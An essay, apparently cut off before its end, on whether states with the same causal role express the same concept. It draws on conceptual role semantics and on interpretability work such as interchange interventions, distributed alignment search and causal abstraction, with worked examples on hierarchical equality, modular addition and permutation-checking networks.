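# Whether two systems whose states play the same causal role share a concept

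## Concepts, causal roles and what the question asks

In the philosophy of mind, a state's causal role is what causes it and what it causes, including what would happen under conditions that never arise. Functionalists hold that this role makes a mental state the kind of state it is. Conceptual role theorists extend the idea to content, or what a thought is about. On their view, a thought is about water because of the part it plays in perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Philosophers have mostly tested these views on imagined creatures such as Martians and androids, but they can now test them on real systems such as artificial neural networks.

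A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of numbers, its activations, and that acquires its settings by training on examples. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activations that appears whenever the input shows or mentions a cat. When the researcher switches the pattern on by hand, the network answers as if there were a cat in the input: the thing has whiskers, it may scratch, it is not a dog. The pattern has the right causes and the right effects. Is it the concept CAT, the same one that people have? (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.)

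### Sharing a concept

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts". To take an example from Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can reuse the first to think that birds sing and the second to think that bats fly. So a concept is a component that can recur in many thoughts, and two thinkers share a concept if they can think the same thoughts with it.

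Two people can share a concept without holding the same beliefs about what it applies to. Suppose one shopper believes that tomatoes are vegetables and another believes that they are fruit. The shoppers have different conceptions of tomatoes, where a conception is the body of beliefs that a thinker attaches to a concept, but both have the concept TOMATO. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) points out that a disagreement is more than "merely verbal" only if the words on both sides express the same concepts. Rey (2010), in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, grants that conceptions vary widely between people, but he objects to a rival account because it neglects the role of concepts in psychological explanation. Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, describe part of this role. They say that sharing a concept lets people keep to one topic by more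 than luck and explains why one person's claim can contradict another's.

A concept also has a reference, which is what it picks out in the world. The reference of a general concept such as TOMATO is its extension, the set of things it applies to. Two different concepts can have the same reference. TABLE SALT and SODIUM CHLORIDE pick out the same stuff, yet a cook who knows both terms could accept that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives this example as a reason to look for the difference in how people reason with the two terms.

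The pattern's extension and the network's beliefs about cats would therefore both be misleading as simple tests for the concept CAT. A pattern that appeared for all cats and nothing else would have the right extension but might still not be CAT. A network with some odd beliefs about cats might have the concept anyway, just as the mistaken shopper has TOMATO.

### From pain to AND

The standard illustration of functionalism is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude version, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, some anxiety and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this account, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whatever the creature is made of.

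Hilary Putnam defended the view as an empirical hypothesis. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975) models a mind as a probabilistic automaton, a device fully described by a table that gives the probability of each next state and of each motor output for every combination of state and sensory input. The table contains no other information about the states, so they could be states of nerve cells or of anything else. Putnam thought this hypothesis more plausible than identifying pain with a kind of brain state, since an octopus and a mammal can both be hungry and their brains probably differ in the relevant chemistry.

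David Lewis reached a similar view by way of definitions. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who tells the company in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and recounts what each of them did. The listeners have never heard these names before, so the names get their meaning from the story, which describes three roles and gives a name to whoever fills each. If the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and that no other trio did, they have to conclude that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard.

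Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind, with mental states as its characters. If we write the story as T[t₁, …, tₙ], where each t names a mental state, and replace the names with variables, we get T[x₁, …, xₙ], a description of n roles in words that someone could understand without knowing any psychology. The names refer to whichever n states are the only ones that together make the description true. In humans, these may turn out to be particular neural states. If they do, it follows logically that the mental states are those neural states. Because the names are defined together, nobody can find out which state one name refers to without also finding out what the others refer to.

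Pain is a poor guide to concepts, however, because it does not obviously have content. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that a state's role makes it a belief rather than a desire. The second, conceptual role semantics, is that a belief's role makes it the belief that snow melts rather than the belief that grass grows. A philosopher could accept the first claim without accepting the second.

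According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilfrid Sellars gave the first systematic version of the view that a concept's role makes it the concept it is. One argument the encyclopedia gives, which draws on Sellars, starts from a thermostat, which responds reliably to temperature but understands nothing about it. Similarly, someone who could only react to red things would not yet have the concept RED. They would also have to know that a red thing is coloured and not blue. So a concept's identity depends partly on inference. Many versions of the view also include moves from the world into thought and from thought into action, which Sellars called "language-entry" and "language-departure" moves.

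Learning in science seems to work this way too. In Block's example, students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them. There are no definitions in more familiar terms for students to learn from.

In his 1987 paper, reproduced in part in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Gilbert Harman argues that words get their meaning from the thoughts and concepts they express, thoughts get their content from the concepts in them, and concepts get theirs from their role in a person's psychology. He starts with concepts because most possible thoughts have no regular use. For example, the belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola has a clear content even though it plays a role in almost nobody's psychology, but the concept BATHE, which is part of that belief, does play a role.

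A state's role in this sense includes only the causes and effects that matter to perception, inference and decision. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares this conceptual role with the culinary role of herring. Herring affect what they eat and what eats them, but their culinary role includes only the causes and effects that have to do with human dining. A state's conceptual role likewise leaves out, for instance, any good that happy thoughts may do to a person's health.

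AND is the favourite example, because here the role seems to do the whole job. A thinker who has AND is disposed to make three moves:

- from P and Q, taken separately, to P AND Q
- from P AND Q to P
- from P AND Q to Q

Harman requires these steps to be immediate and obvious to the thinker, though they are tendencies that other considerations can override. Suppose a thinker has some unknown way, C, of combining two thoughts, takes exactly these steps with it, and never goes from a truth to a falsehood by taking them. When P and Q are both true, the first step leads to C(P, Q), so C(P, Q) must be true. When P is false, C(P, Q) must be false, or the second step would lead from a truth to a falsehood. The third step gives the same result for Q. So C(P, Q) is true only when P and Q are both true, which is the truth table for "and". If C meant "or", the first step would still preserve truth,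 but the other two could lead from a truth to a falsehood. We can therefore work out what C means without looking inside the thinker or asking what C resembles.

It is less clear that other concepts work this way. In an encyclopedia entry, also among the University of Hong Kong excerpts, Block raises the worry that logical words are a poor model for concepts in general, because one of the most important features of most concepts is that they refer to objects. AND does not refer to a physical object. Chalmers (2021), who favours a theory of this family, notes in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* that inference relates one mental state to another, whereas the truth of a thought depends on a relation between mind and world. He proposes that perception supplies a first layer of content without inference, and that inference builds the rest on it. On that account, the success with AND would carry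 over to CAT only if something other than inference had already tied some of the thinker's states to the world.

### The sufficiency thesis and its four open settings

On these views, Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, explains, a state's role makes it a mental state and also gives it "the specific content that it has". From there it is a short step to the sufficiency thesis. If role fixes content, then two states cannot differ in content unless they differ in role. Stated more carefully:

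If a state of system A plays the same causal role in A as a state of system B plays in B, then the two states express the same concept.

The thesis is only that having the same causal role is sufficient for sharing a concept. It leaves open whether states with different roles can express the same concept, as the two shoppers' thoughts about tomatoes seem to. It is also incomplete. Block calls what counts as sameness of role "the crucial question" for the theory but gives no criterion, and "same role" has no definite meaning until someone settles at least four things.

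One problem is how to match the states of the two systems. The role of AND in Ann's thinking involves her thoughts P, Q and P AND Q, so an observer who wants to find the same role in Ben's thinking must first decide which of his states correspond to those. Hartry Field's definition, the most exact one available, illustrates the difficulty. As Block reports it, sentences A and B have the same role if and only if they have the same conditional probability relative to every other sentence C, or Pr(A | C) = Pr(B | C). This is well defined within one person's thinking, but to compare two people the observer needs to know which of Ben's sentences corresponds to Ann's C, and that looks like the question the definition was meant to answer.

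If the rules for matching states to roles are loose enough, almost any system can also count as having almost any role. Putnam knew that one physical system realizes many automata at once, so he treated a system's organization as relative to a description of it. He remarked in passing that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description". In work on neural networks, the matching is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the terms of a simple model, and researchers have to choose which functions to allow.

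Whether two states play the same role also depends on how much detail the role includes. If Ann takes longer than Ben to reason from P AND Q to P, hardly anyone would conclude that they mean different things. It is less clear whether TIGER has the same role for two people if only one of them is ready to infer DANGEROUS from it, which is Block's example, or if they differ over the step from TIGER to ANIMAL. If every inference counts, two people with different beliefs never have quite the same role for any concept. (Holism about content is the view that all, or nearly all, inferences count.) If only the inferences that seem definitional count, CAT and DOG have the same role, since each leads to ANIMAL and not much else. Block guesses that a scientific notion of meaning will replace the yes-or-no question with degrees of similarity. That may well be right for psychology. A test on a network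 would then produce a similarity score instead of a verdict of "same concept", and somebody would still have to decide how high a score is high enough.

An account of causal role must also specify which situations count. A state might follow the rules for AND with every pair of thoughts that has ever come up but break them with a pair that has not. Block therefore counts both what a thought actually does and what it would have done if the stimuli or the thinker's other states had been different. This wider range includes situations in which the thinker makes mistakes, such as taking a coyote for a dog. If those mistakes are part of the role, the role seems to be that of a concept that applies to some coyotes. Some theorists idealize the errors away, as physicists leave friction out of the law of free fall. Others count only the moves a thinker ought to make. Both approaches need a way to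 tell errors from correct uses without already knowing which concept the thinker is using.

Finally, we have to decide where each system ends. For Block, conceptual roles are narrow. They "stop at the skin", beginning with what reaches the sense organs and ending with movements of the body. Harman's roles are wide, extending to the things that a person sees and handles, and even to things in the past and future. This choice determines whether conceptual role theorists accept the sufficiency thesis. Block does not accept it for narrow roles. On his two-factor theory, a narrow role supplies one component of meaning and the thinker's relations to the world supply another, so two thinkers can be alike on the inside and think about different things. (The view that content depends partly on surroundings, history or community is called externalism.) Harman needs no second factor because his roles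 already include the world. A researcher studying a network faces the same choice when deciding whether the system ends at the pixels and words that go into it or also includes the cats that people photographed and wrote about.

With these settings specified, the thesis is that s and t express the same concept if they have the same role under matching M, at level of detail D, across situations S, with boundary B. Different settings produce claims of very different strength. With a loose matching, little detail and a handful of situations, the thesis is surely false. With every setting at its strictest, it is hard to deny, but no two people meet its condition, so it cannot explain how the two shoppers share TOMATO. A defender needs settings strict enough to distinguish CAT from DOG but loose enough that ordinary people share both. Each of the nine cases that follow varies one of the four settings.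 For example, networks that reach the same answers by different algorithms challenge the choice of level of detail, and identical speakers in different surroundings challenge the choice of boundary.

### Two separate doubts

Researchers compare roles inside networks using interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, but replace a chosen internal state with the value it takes on another input, the source. If the state plays the role they suspect, the output should change exactly as that role implies.

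A small network might receive reports on the front and back doors of a house and answer "secure" only when both are locked. A researcher suspects that an internal state stands for THE FRONT IS LOCKED AND THE BACK IS LOCKED. In the base input the back door is open, and in the source input both doors are locked. The researcher runs the network on the base input but sets the suspected state to the value it has on the source input. If the answer changes to "secure", although the input still describes an open door, then the state has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. The experiment creates a situation that would otherwise never arise, so it bears on causal role more directly than observing the network's ordinary behaviour does.

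The researcher's evidence is open to doubt. The network's answer would also have changed if the state stood only for "say 'secure'". The researcher may have tried many states and matchings and kept the one that worked, or the state may behave differently on untested inputs. The experiment also tests only part of the role of AND. The network gets from two facts to their conjunction, but it may have no way to get from the conjunction back to either fact, and the derivation above needed those steps too. More tests, on more inputs and with stricter rules for choosing the matching, can answer such doubts.

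The other doubt would remain even if everyone knew that the roles matched in every situation and at every level of detail. A philosopher could still ask whether the network has the concept that people have, or only a state that plays the same role. Further interventions cannot answer this question, because the philosopher has already granted everything they could establish, so an answer has to come from an argument about what concepts are.

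Objections to the test and objections to the sufficiency thesis are easy to confuse, because both can be put as "it passed the test, but does it have the concept?" A network that passes by some trick is evidence against the test but not against the thesis, since the roles never matched. Only a case in which the roles match and the concepts still differ counts against the thesis. Even then, a defender can ask whether the roles would still match if they were described in finer detail or if the system's boundary were drawn more widely.

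## A network that judges whether two pairs match

SAME is a good concept to begin with because researchers have looked for its role inside trained networks, using a task small enough to work through by hand. In this task, called hierarchical equality, a subject sees two pairs of items and decides whether the pairs match. They match if each pair contains two identical items or if each contains two different items. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) match, but (A, B, C, C) does not.

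The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version of this task in 1983. Psychologists use it to test for abstract thought, since the subject has to compare two relations rather than two objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not shown success. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees succeed only if someone gives them explicit symbols to work with.

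### One swap by hand

An obvious way to solve the task is to check the first pair, check the second pair and compare the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this down as a causal model, a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the values of others. The four inputs, A1 to A4, are each 0 or 1. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

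- B1 = [A1 = A2]
- B2 = [A3 = A4]
- C = [B1 = B2]

We run the model by setting the inputs and computing the other variables in order. We intervene on it by replacing a variable's rule with a fixed value. For instance, if we hold B2 at 1, A3 and A4 no longer affect it, but it still affects C.

An interchange intervention might use (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source. On the base, the two values in the first pair are equal and those in the second are not, so B1 = 1, B2 = 0 and C = 0. On the source, B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. When the base is run with B1 held at 0, its value on the source, B2 is still 0, so B1 and B2 agree and C = 1.

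The answer is 0 on both inputs but 1 after the swap. If B1 had stood only for the final answer, the swap would have copied a 0 from the source into the base, and the answer would have stayed 0. The earlier locked-doors example could not rule this possibility out, because its answer after the swap was the same as the source's answer.

### A network built to fit

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small neural network whose weights they chose by hand. With ReLU(n) as the larger of n and 0, its first layer computes four numbers from the inputs x1 to x4:

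- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If the first two items are alike, H1 and H2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. So p = H1 + H2 is 0 for a pair that is alike and 1 for a pair that differs, and q = H3 + H4 works the same way for the second pair. The second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The first two of these add up to |p − q|, and the output is

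Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

The network's answer is "match" when Y is 0. If both pairs are alike, every term is 0. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If only one differs, the sum is 1 − 0.99, so Y = 0.01 and the answer is "no match". The minus signs are essential because with +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98 and the answer would wrongly be "no match". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger network for the same task that has the same form, with −(1 − ε) in place of −0.99.

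The swap from before has the predicted effect on this network:

| Run | B1, B2 | C | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 |
| Source (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 |
| Base, with the first pair's state from the source | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The relation between the simple model and this network is constructive abstraction. Each variable of the simple model gets its own set of network variables, without overlaps, and a map from their values to its own. B1 gets H1 and H2, and the map gives 1 if they are equal. B2 gets H3 and H4 in the same way. C gets Y, and the map gives 1 if Y is 0 or less. The second layer has no counterpart and drops out. Let L be the network, H the simple model, τ all the maps taken together, and ω the function that pairs each intervention i on the network with one on the simple model.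 The simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then run the simple model.

The condition covers only some of the interventions that a researcher could make. No input sets both H1 and H2 to 1, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. If someone forced both to 1, the map would classify the pair as alike because the two numbers are equal, but p would be 2 and the rest of the network would classify the pair as different. The fit is therefore exact only for states that some input produces. Interchange interventions copy each set of variables from such a state, but they can combine sets whose values never occur together. The range of situations was one of the settings that the sufficiency thesis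 left open, and here even a perfect fit depends on it.

### When no neuron has the role

Training rarely produces such a tidy network. Usually each neuron contributes to several variables at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes AND. Its two inputs are 0 or 1, and its two neurons hold those inputs after a rotation through 20°:

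- H1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°
- H2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if H1 + H2 − 1.8 is above 0, which is correct for all four input combinations. Suppose a researcher guesses that H1 stands for the first input and tests this with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). If the guess is right, copying H1 from the source into the base should change the output to "true", because both inputs would then be 1. But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output stays "false". The test fails because H1 mixes both inputs, so copying it transfers only part of the first input, along with part of the second.

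The researcher can instead rotate the pair (H1, H2) back through 20°, which gives new coordinates that are exactly x1 and x2. Copying the first coordinate from the source and then undoing the rotation gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The network encodes the variable in a combination of H1 and H2 rather than in a single neuron.

Geiger, Harding and Icard build this into their account of what it means to implement a computation. A translation is a one-to-one redescription of a system's variables, so it loses no information. On their account, a system implements a computation if a simple model of that computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. They call this relation abstraction under translation. The researcher chooses which class of translations to allow, such as rotations, and this choice settles how to match the states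 of the two systems. The class must be limited because a theorem shows that, if all translations count, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task under mild conditions.

### Searching for the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by training:

1. Train a network until it solves the task, then freeze its weights.
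2. Pick a base, a source and a variable of the simple model. Swap that variable in the simple model and record the answer, which becomes the target.
3. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many dimensions to give the variable.
4. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R, copy the chosen dimensions from the source into the base, undo the rotation and run the remaining layers.
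5. Compare the network's answer with the target, adjust R slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with new inputs.

If h is the layer's list of activations and K is the matrix that keeps the untouched dimensions and sets the others to zero, the fourth step replaces h(base) with

R⁻¹(K R h(base) + (I − K) R h(source)).

The search changes only R. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts. Guessing scores about 0.50 on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers. Researchers still use the method on language models. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to how these models track pronouns.

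For hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers on 1.92 million examples. Each item was a list of random numbers, and two items were alike if the lists were identical. The networks made no errors, even on items that had not appeared in training. The researchers then compared three simple models. One has a variable for each pair's relation, one has a variable for the first pair's relation only, and one has a variable for the identity of the first item and leaves all the comparing to the last step. All three solve the task perfectly, so the networks' ordinary answers could not show which of them fits. These are the best scores:

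| Variables in the simple model | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 | Best block of neurons, layer 1 | Neurons closest to the rotation, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First relation only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first item | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The first layer has separate dimensions for each relation, but only after a rotation. By the third layer the scores are at chance, presumably because the network has already combined the relations into an answer. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions assigned to each relation, which uses the whole layer, but two dimensions for each were enough to score 0.97.

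None of the groupings of neurons that the researchers tried came close, but they tried only 32, all of them blocks of adjacent neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, so some scattered grouping might have done better. This hardly matters for the sufficiency thesis, since a functionalist has no reason to expect a role to belong to a particular set of neurons.

A more important question is whether the search could have produced the score by itself. The published scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the same swaps that the researchers used to find the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, which scores the rotation on new swaps. Overfitting is unlikely here, because a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles and the training set had 640,000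 examples. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. The score stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A score of 1.00 from 16 neurons is therefore good evidence that the relations are there, though it would be weaker evidence if it came from an enormous layer.

The search doesn't always succeed, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in arithmetic with four-digit numbers, in two versions of a language model. On new problems, swapping the supposed carry produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Guessing would score far below 50% here because the model has to produce an exact number, but the results are still poor for a variable that anyone doing the sum on paper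 would use.

### A relation or a pair of items?

A perfect score doesn't show what the network has stored. The dimensions for the first relation might hold the two items themselves, and later layers might compare them. Swapping those dimensions would then have the same effect on the answer. So Geiger and colleagues searched inside the dimensions they had found for a smaller part that held the identity of the first item. The best score was 0.51, and they concluded that the network encodes the relation abstractly.

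In a second experiment, the same check gave the opposite result. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, then he is talking to someone in a car. A variable for whether the first word entails the second reached an IIA of 1.00. But half of its dimensions were enough to swap the identity of a word, with scores of 0.97 and 0.98, so the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of word representations.

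Both states passed the first test perfectly, so it did not determine what they represented. A state that stands for a relation and a state that lists the two related items have the same role in the simple model's terms, and differ only when we describe the role in more detail. A defender of the sufficiency thesis can easily accept this, since the two states were never alike at every level. The conclusion about SAME is a little less secure than the one about entailment, because it depends on the second search having found nothing. That search looked only for the first item, and only for a form of storage that a rotation could separate out.

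### From role to content

So far, "the first pair is alike" has been a label that researchers gave to a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask what would make it the content of a state. Suppose a three-year-old solves a version of the task in which the first pair are shapes and the second pair are faces. If we explain this by saying that she carries out the simple model's computation, we imply that some structure in her mind corresponds to B2 and means that the two faces have the same expression. We would then need to explain why it has that meaning.

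Their answer starts from an assumption: the inputs and outputs already have content. A3 and A4 stand for the expressions of the two faces, and C stands for yes or no. Only the variables in between need an explanation. For these they use three conditions from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A state R represents a property P in a task if:

- **Information:** R carries information about P.
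- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** R could misrepresent P.

B2 meets all three conditions. Its value indicates whether the expressions match. The model needs that value to get C right. And if both faces are smiling but someone sets B2 to 0, B2 has the wrong value, and so does C as long as B1 is correct.

Geiger, Harding and Icard call it a natural "functionalist" suggestion that a physical state in the network or the child inherits the content of the variable in the simple model that it realizes. The state only needs to stand in the right causal relations. In the hand-built network, H3 and H4 together would mean that the expressions match. In a trained network, a region in the rotated activation space would carry that content. If the suggestion is right, interchange interventions are evidence about what a network represents as well as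 about how it works.

The bearer of the content can be very hard to find. In another circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard, D1 = [A1 = A2], D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and C copies D2. No other part of the circuit uses D1. Yet if we define B1 as D1 and B2 as [D1 = D2], this circuit translates exactly into the simple model. To set B1 to 0, a researcher has to hold D1 at 0 and also rewrite the rule for D2 so that it computes whether A3 and A4 differ. For cases like this, Geiger, Harding and Icard identify the bearer of the content with the operation that the researcher performs. They see a sense in which the circuit represents the first pair as alike when it is alike, because the operation that sets B1 to 1 would then change nothing. This seems too generous. D1 has no effect on the answer, so on an ordinary reading it fails the second condition. The rewritten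 rule also describes what the researcher would do to the circuit rather than anything the circuit does.

### What the argument takes for granted

The assumption about inputs and outputs does a good deal of the work. Let A3 and A4 stand for two coins, heads or tails, instead of two faces. Nothing in the model changes, but B2 now means that the coins landed alike. The role of B2 inside the model is the same in both cases and its content is not. What the argument supports, then, is a conditional form of the sufficiency thesis:

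If two states play the same role in systems whose inputs and outputs have the same contents, the states have the same content.

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not claim more than this. They mention the view that a state's content is nothing more than its causal role, but say they need not commit to it. Harding stipulates the task and sets aside how a model's states come to be about the world. This leaves externalists and their opponents to debate what gives inputs their content.

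The assumption is easier to accept for SAME than it would be for CAT. When coins replace faces, the things B2 compares change, but its output still indicates whether they are the same. This depends, however, on what the input values mean for each coin. If 1 meant heads for the first coin and tails for the second, the same rule would give 1 exactly when the coins landed differently.

The condition on misrepresentation raises a harder problem. Suppose a network fits the simple model on every input except one pair of different items. That pair puts the network into the state it normally enters for items that are alike, so it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the two items as alike. But we could write another model that replaces B2 with a variable that is 1 for all pairs that are alike and for this odd pair. That model fits the network perfectly, and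 according to it the network represented the odd pair correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge that, on their theory, the network strictly implements the second model and not the first.

We can therefore say that the network made a mistake only if we prefer the model that fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible reasons to prefer it. A larger system around the network might treat the wrong answer as an error and push the network towards the simpler model, or the simpler model might better predict what the network will do next. A functionalist can accept the first reason, because it adds the answer's effects on a wider system to the state's causal role. The second reason is about what is useful to the person explaining the network. If that usefulness is what makes the state mean SAME rather than the odd variant, then the causal role alone does not determine what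 the state means.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop this condition. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who uses only highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. An accurate map can also lead someone reliably astray if they hold it the wrong way round. So a map's accuracy does not by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. This is a fair objection to a general definition of representation, but it does not help with the odd pair. Whether or not error belongs in the definition, someone who says the network has the concept SAME needs a reason to choose it over the variant.

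### Sameness here and sameness there

Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from the station to one shopping centre. Likewise, a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. A single task may be enough for judging a particular claim about a particular network, but it is not enough for a concept, which a thinker can reuse in many thoughts.

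In the simple model of hierarchical equality, B1 represents whether the first pair is alike and B2 represents whether the second pair is alike. Each is a complete judgement with its own rule. A person who makes both judgements presumably uses one concept, SAME, twice, and perhaps a third time to judge that the two relations are the same. Nothing in the simple model corresponds to that shared component. The rules for B1 and B2 have the same form, but that doesn't amount to sharing a component, since two separate calculators that both add also follow rules of the same form.

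Geiger and colleagues always swapped the first pair's relation into the first pair's place, and the second pair's into the second's. Their scores are evidence that the network represents both relations, but they don't show whether the two representations share a common part. To test this, a researcher could take the state for "alike" from the first pair's dimensions, insert it into the second pair's dimensions using a single fixed correspondence between the two, and see whether the later layers treated it as "alike" there too. Success might not be enough to show a common part, because a correspondence is easy to find when there are only two values to match. It would be more convincing if the same correspondence also worked for other relations, such as one item being larger than the other.

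## Networks that give the same answers by different algorithms

A functionalist expects one role to have many possible occupants. Putnam's octopus and mammal can both be hungry although their brains differ, and philosophers call this possibility multiple realizability. Putnam used it against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument that a kind of state that occurs in physically different forms cannot be identical to any one of them. Because the theory covers every kind of mental state, a single counterexample would refute it.

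Jerry Fodor extended the argument to sciences such as economics. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a “special science”*, quotes his example of payment. People have paid with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but only economics has a category that covers them all. In the same way, a brain and a neural network might share a concept without sharing any physical property that would explain why.

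These examples leave open how similarly the occupants of a causal role must work. A functionalist does not care whether a sorting machine is made of silicon or nerve cells. It is less clear how a functionalist should treat two machines that always give the same answer if one sorts and the other counts.

### The problem of grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that philosophers describe minds in less detail than brains. Philosophers count human hunger and octopus hunger as one state because both lead to eating, but they count the brain states as different because of small differences in anatomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bechtel and Mundale think this mismatch disappears once we describe both at the same level of detail. The two brains have a lot in common when described coarsely, and the two kinds of hunger differ when described finely.

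Lawrence Shapiro turns this into a dilemma, which the encyclopedia illustrates with corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design count as one way of being a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. But if two devices differ in how they do their job, there is little reason to group them together, since the only laws they share are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

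Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's functions are so entangled with its chemistry that few other materials could perform all of them. Cao accepts that a functionalism this detailed is "chauvinistic", meaning that it restricts minds to things very much like us. Cao is more open to multiple realization for narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer details matter. Most networks that researchers can analyse closely have such narrow abilities.

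Even when two networks give the same answers, it is hard to settle how finely to describe the causal roles of their states. Networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 because the numbers start again after 12, place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Some then add the two angles, as if moving the hour hand forward from 8 by six hours. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that others instead take the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 6, that point lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock. The two algorithms have different weak spots. The second has trouble with opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which gives no direction.

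Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. Both arrange the numbers around several circles, in a different order on each. Each neuron responds to a group of possible answers that are close together on one circle, and the correct answer is the one with the most support from all the circles combined. McCracken and colleagues compare the remaining differences to those between two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. Both accounts can be right, because adding angles and taking halfway points are different steps that carry out the same more general plan.

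### Six ways to recognize a permutation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied a task for which they had written the algorithms. The network receives a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, and must decide whether the list is a permutation, meaning it contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. For lists of three numbers, (3, 1, 2) is a permutation and (1, 2, 2) is not.

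Four of Sun and Toneva's six algorithms sort the list and then check it in different ways. One subtracts neighbouring numbers and checks that all the differences are equal. Another checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two, which they call counting-based, look for repeats. This works because there are only ten possible numbers, so a list of ten without repeats must contain them all. One of these algorithms replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeats in the result. It turns (3, 1, 2) into (2, 0, 1), which has no repeats, and (1, 2, 2) into (0, 1, 1), where 1 appears twice.

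Sun and Toneva wrote each algorithm in a language whose programs convert directly into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They then produced 100 networks for each algorithm, with varied shapes and two to six layers, using interchange interventions during training to keep the algorithm the same. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate.

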